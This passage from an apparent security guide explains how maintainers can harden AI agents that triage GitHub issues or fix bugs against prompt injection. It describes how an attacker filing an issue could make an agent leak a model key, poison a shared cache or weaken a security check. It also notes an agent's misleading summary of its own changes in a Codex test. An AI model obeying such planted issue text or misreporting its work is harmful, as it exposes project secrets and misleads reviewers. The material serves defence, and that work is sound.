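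The simplest fix is to give an agent that answers strangers no access to private repositories. If it needs that access, a person can approve each comment before it is posted. Scanning comments for secrets would help less, because it would miss private text that doesn't look like a key.

Maintainers may also rely on the agent's written instructions for some of these limits, though telling an agent to use only read-only commands is much weaker than giving it a read-only token. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) reports instructions about sandboxes, permissions or similar restrictions in 13.9 percent of the GitHub workflows it studied, and instructions about prompt injection in 9.4 percent. These figures don't show how many workflows are unsafe, since the platform can enforce restrictions that the instructions never mention.

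### A triage agent that loses one power at a time

An agent that sorts every new issue in a public project might have a shell, a token that can change code and issues, an open network connection, a key for the model provider, and a cache that it shares with the nightly release job. In the worst case, anyone who files an issue can make the agent do anything this access allows.

The maintainer removes one power at a time, and each stays removed:

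| Power removed | What the agent can no longer do | Attack that ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write token, replaced with a read-only one | Change the project's code or issues with its own token | Adding a backdoor directly to the project |
| 2. Shared cache | Leave files that the release job will run | Stealing the publish token as in the Cline case |
| 3. Network connection, except the harness's link to the model provider | Upload data or download programs | Sending the model key to an attacker's server |
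| 4. Shell | Run commands or read keys held by other programs | Printing the model key in a public log |

After the first step, the agent can still poison the cache, as Cline's triage agent could, unless GitHub's newer read-only caches prevent it.

After the second step, the attacker can no longer reach the release through the cache, but he can still steal the model key and run programs on the temporary machine. The third step stops him from uploading the key, unless the restriction has an exception he can use. For example, if the maintainer leaves GitHub reachable, the attacker could put a token for his own account in the issue and have the agent use it to post the key.

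Even without a network connection, a secret can leak through anything the workflow publishes, such as a log or the agent's reply. The fourth step removes the agent's means of finding the key. The maintainer also has to remove tools that can read arbitrary files without a shell, such as Claude Code's Read tool.

Removing the shell would probably help the maintainer most, because poisoning the cache also requires running code. The other changes are still worth making, because harnesses have repeatedly allowed commands that their developers meant to block.

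The agent can now only read the issue and return an answer. A separate job accepts one label from a fixed list and applies it. An attacker can still get the issue mislabeled, perhaps to hide a real security report, but a maintainer can correct that. The label must not trigger a workflow with more permissions, because the attacker could then use the label to reach that workflow.

If the agent may also write free text, the attacker could make it post a comment under the project's name telling users to install a malicious package. Limiting the agent to a fixed set of replies prevents this but makes it less helpful. The agent can also no longer run the software to check whether a reported bug is real.

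### Agents that must read issues and change code

Triage is easier to secure because a label contains so little information. An agent that fixes bugs has to use what a stranger wrote and produce new code, so its owner can't remove either ability without ending the job. A 2025 paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations accepts this trade-off. It aims to constrain agents to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*), although many people want a coding agent because it can attempt such tasks.

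In tests, the system fixed about a third fewer bugs with the form, while Twin Agent showed no overall loss. A company that receives thousands of bug reports might reasonably decide that a third is too much to lose, especially if its agent works in an isolated copy of the project with no secrets, where the remaining danger is the code itself.

Neither design can guarantee that the code is safe. Jacob and colleagues say that an attacker could make the quarantined agent supply misleading information, which they don't count as prompt injection. For example, a false bug report might claim that a security check rejects valid users, and the agent might weaken the check in response. The report would need no hidden instruction, and the harmful change would arrive in an ordinary pull request. A human programmer could make the same mistake, but might take longer and ask more questions first.

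The published tests don't measure this risk. Their attacks tried to make agents create a file, delete one or add a meaningless code to one. A person reading the proposed changes would probably notice any of these, so the high success rates against undefended agents overstate how many of the attacks would get past a careful review. The low success rates against defended agents are little evidence of how well the defenses stop changes that look like a reasonable repair.

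Review works best when a change is visible and unrelated to the reported bug. For example, a reviewer can ask why a translation request altered the login code or added a new package. The reviewer should compare the change with the visible issue rather than rely on the agent's summary, which may be misleading, as it was in NVIDIA's test of Codex.

Review is less reliable when the harmful part is small or sits in a file that people rarely read, like the lock file in Trail of Bits' demonstration. A separate job could catch that change by rebuilding the file from the project's list of packages and comparing the two versions. No similar comparison exists for a subtle mistake in the program's logic, and tests help only if one of them covers the weakened behaviour.

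A second agent can help the reviewer, but an attacker may be able to manipulate that agent too. Isbarov and colleagues tried letting a review agent give advice but not merge code by itself. All nine of their attacks still achieved their original aims, including four that corrupted the review. The restriction left the merge decision to a person, who might rely on the agent's false assurance.

Reviewing a pull request also can't reveal everything the agent did while preparing it. The agent may have copied a key or altered a shared cache even if the changes it submitted are harmless. A reviewer who wants to run the new code before accepting it should use a disposable environment without secrets, because on their own computer the code would have their permissions.
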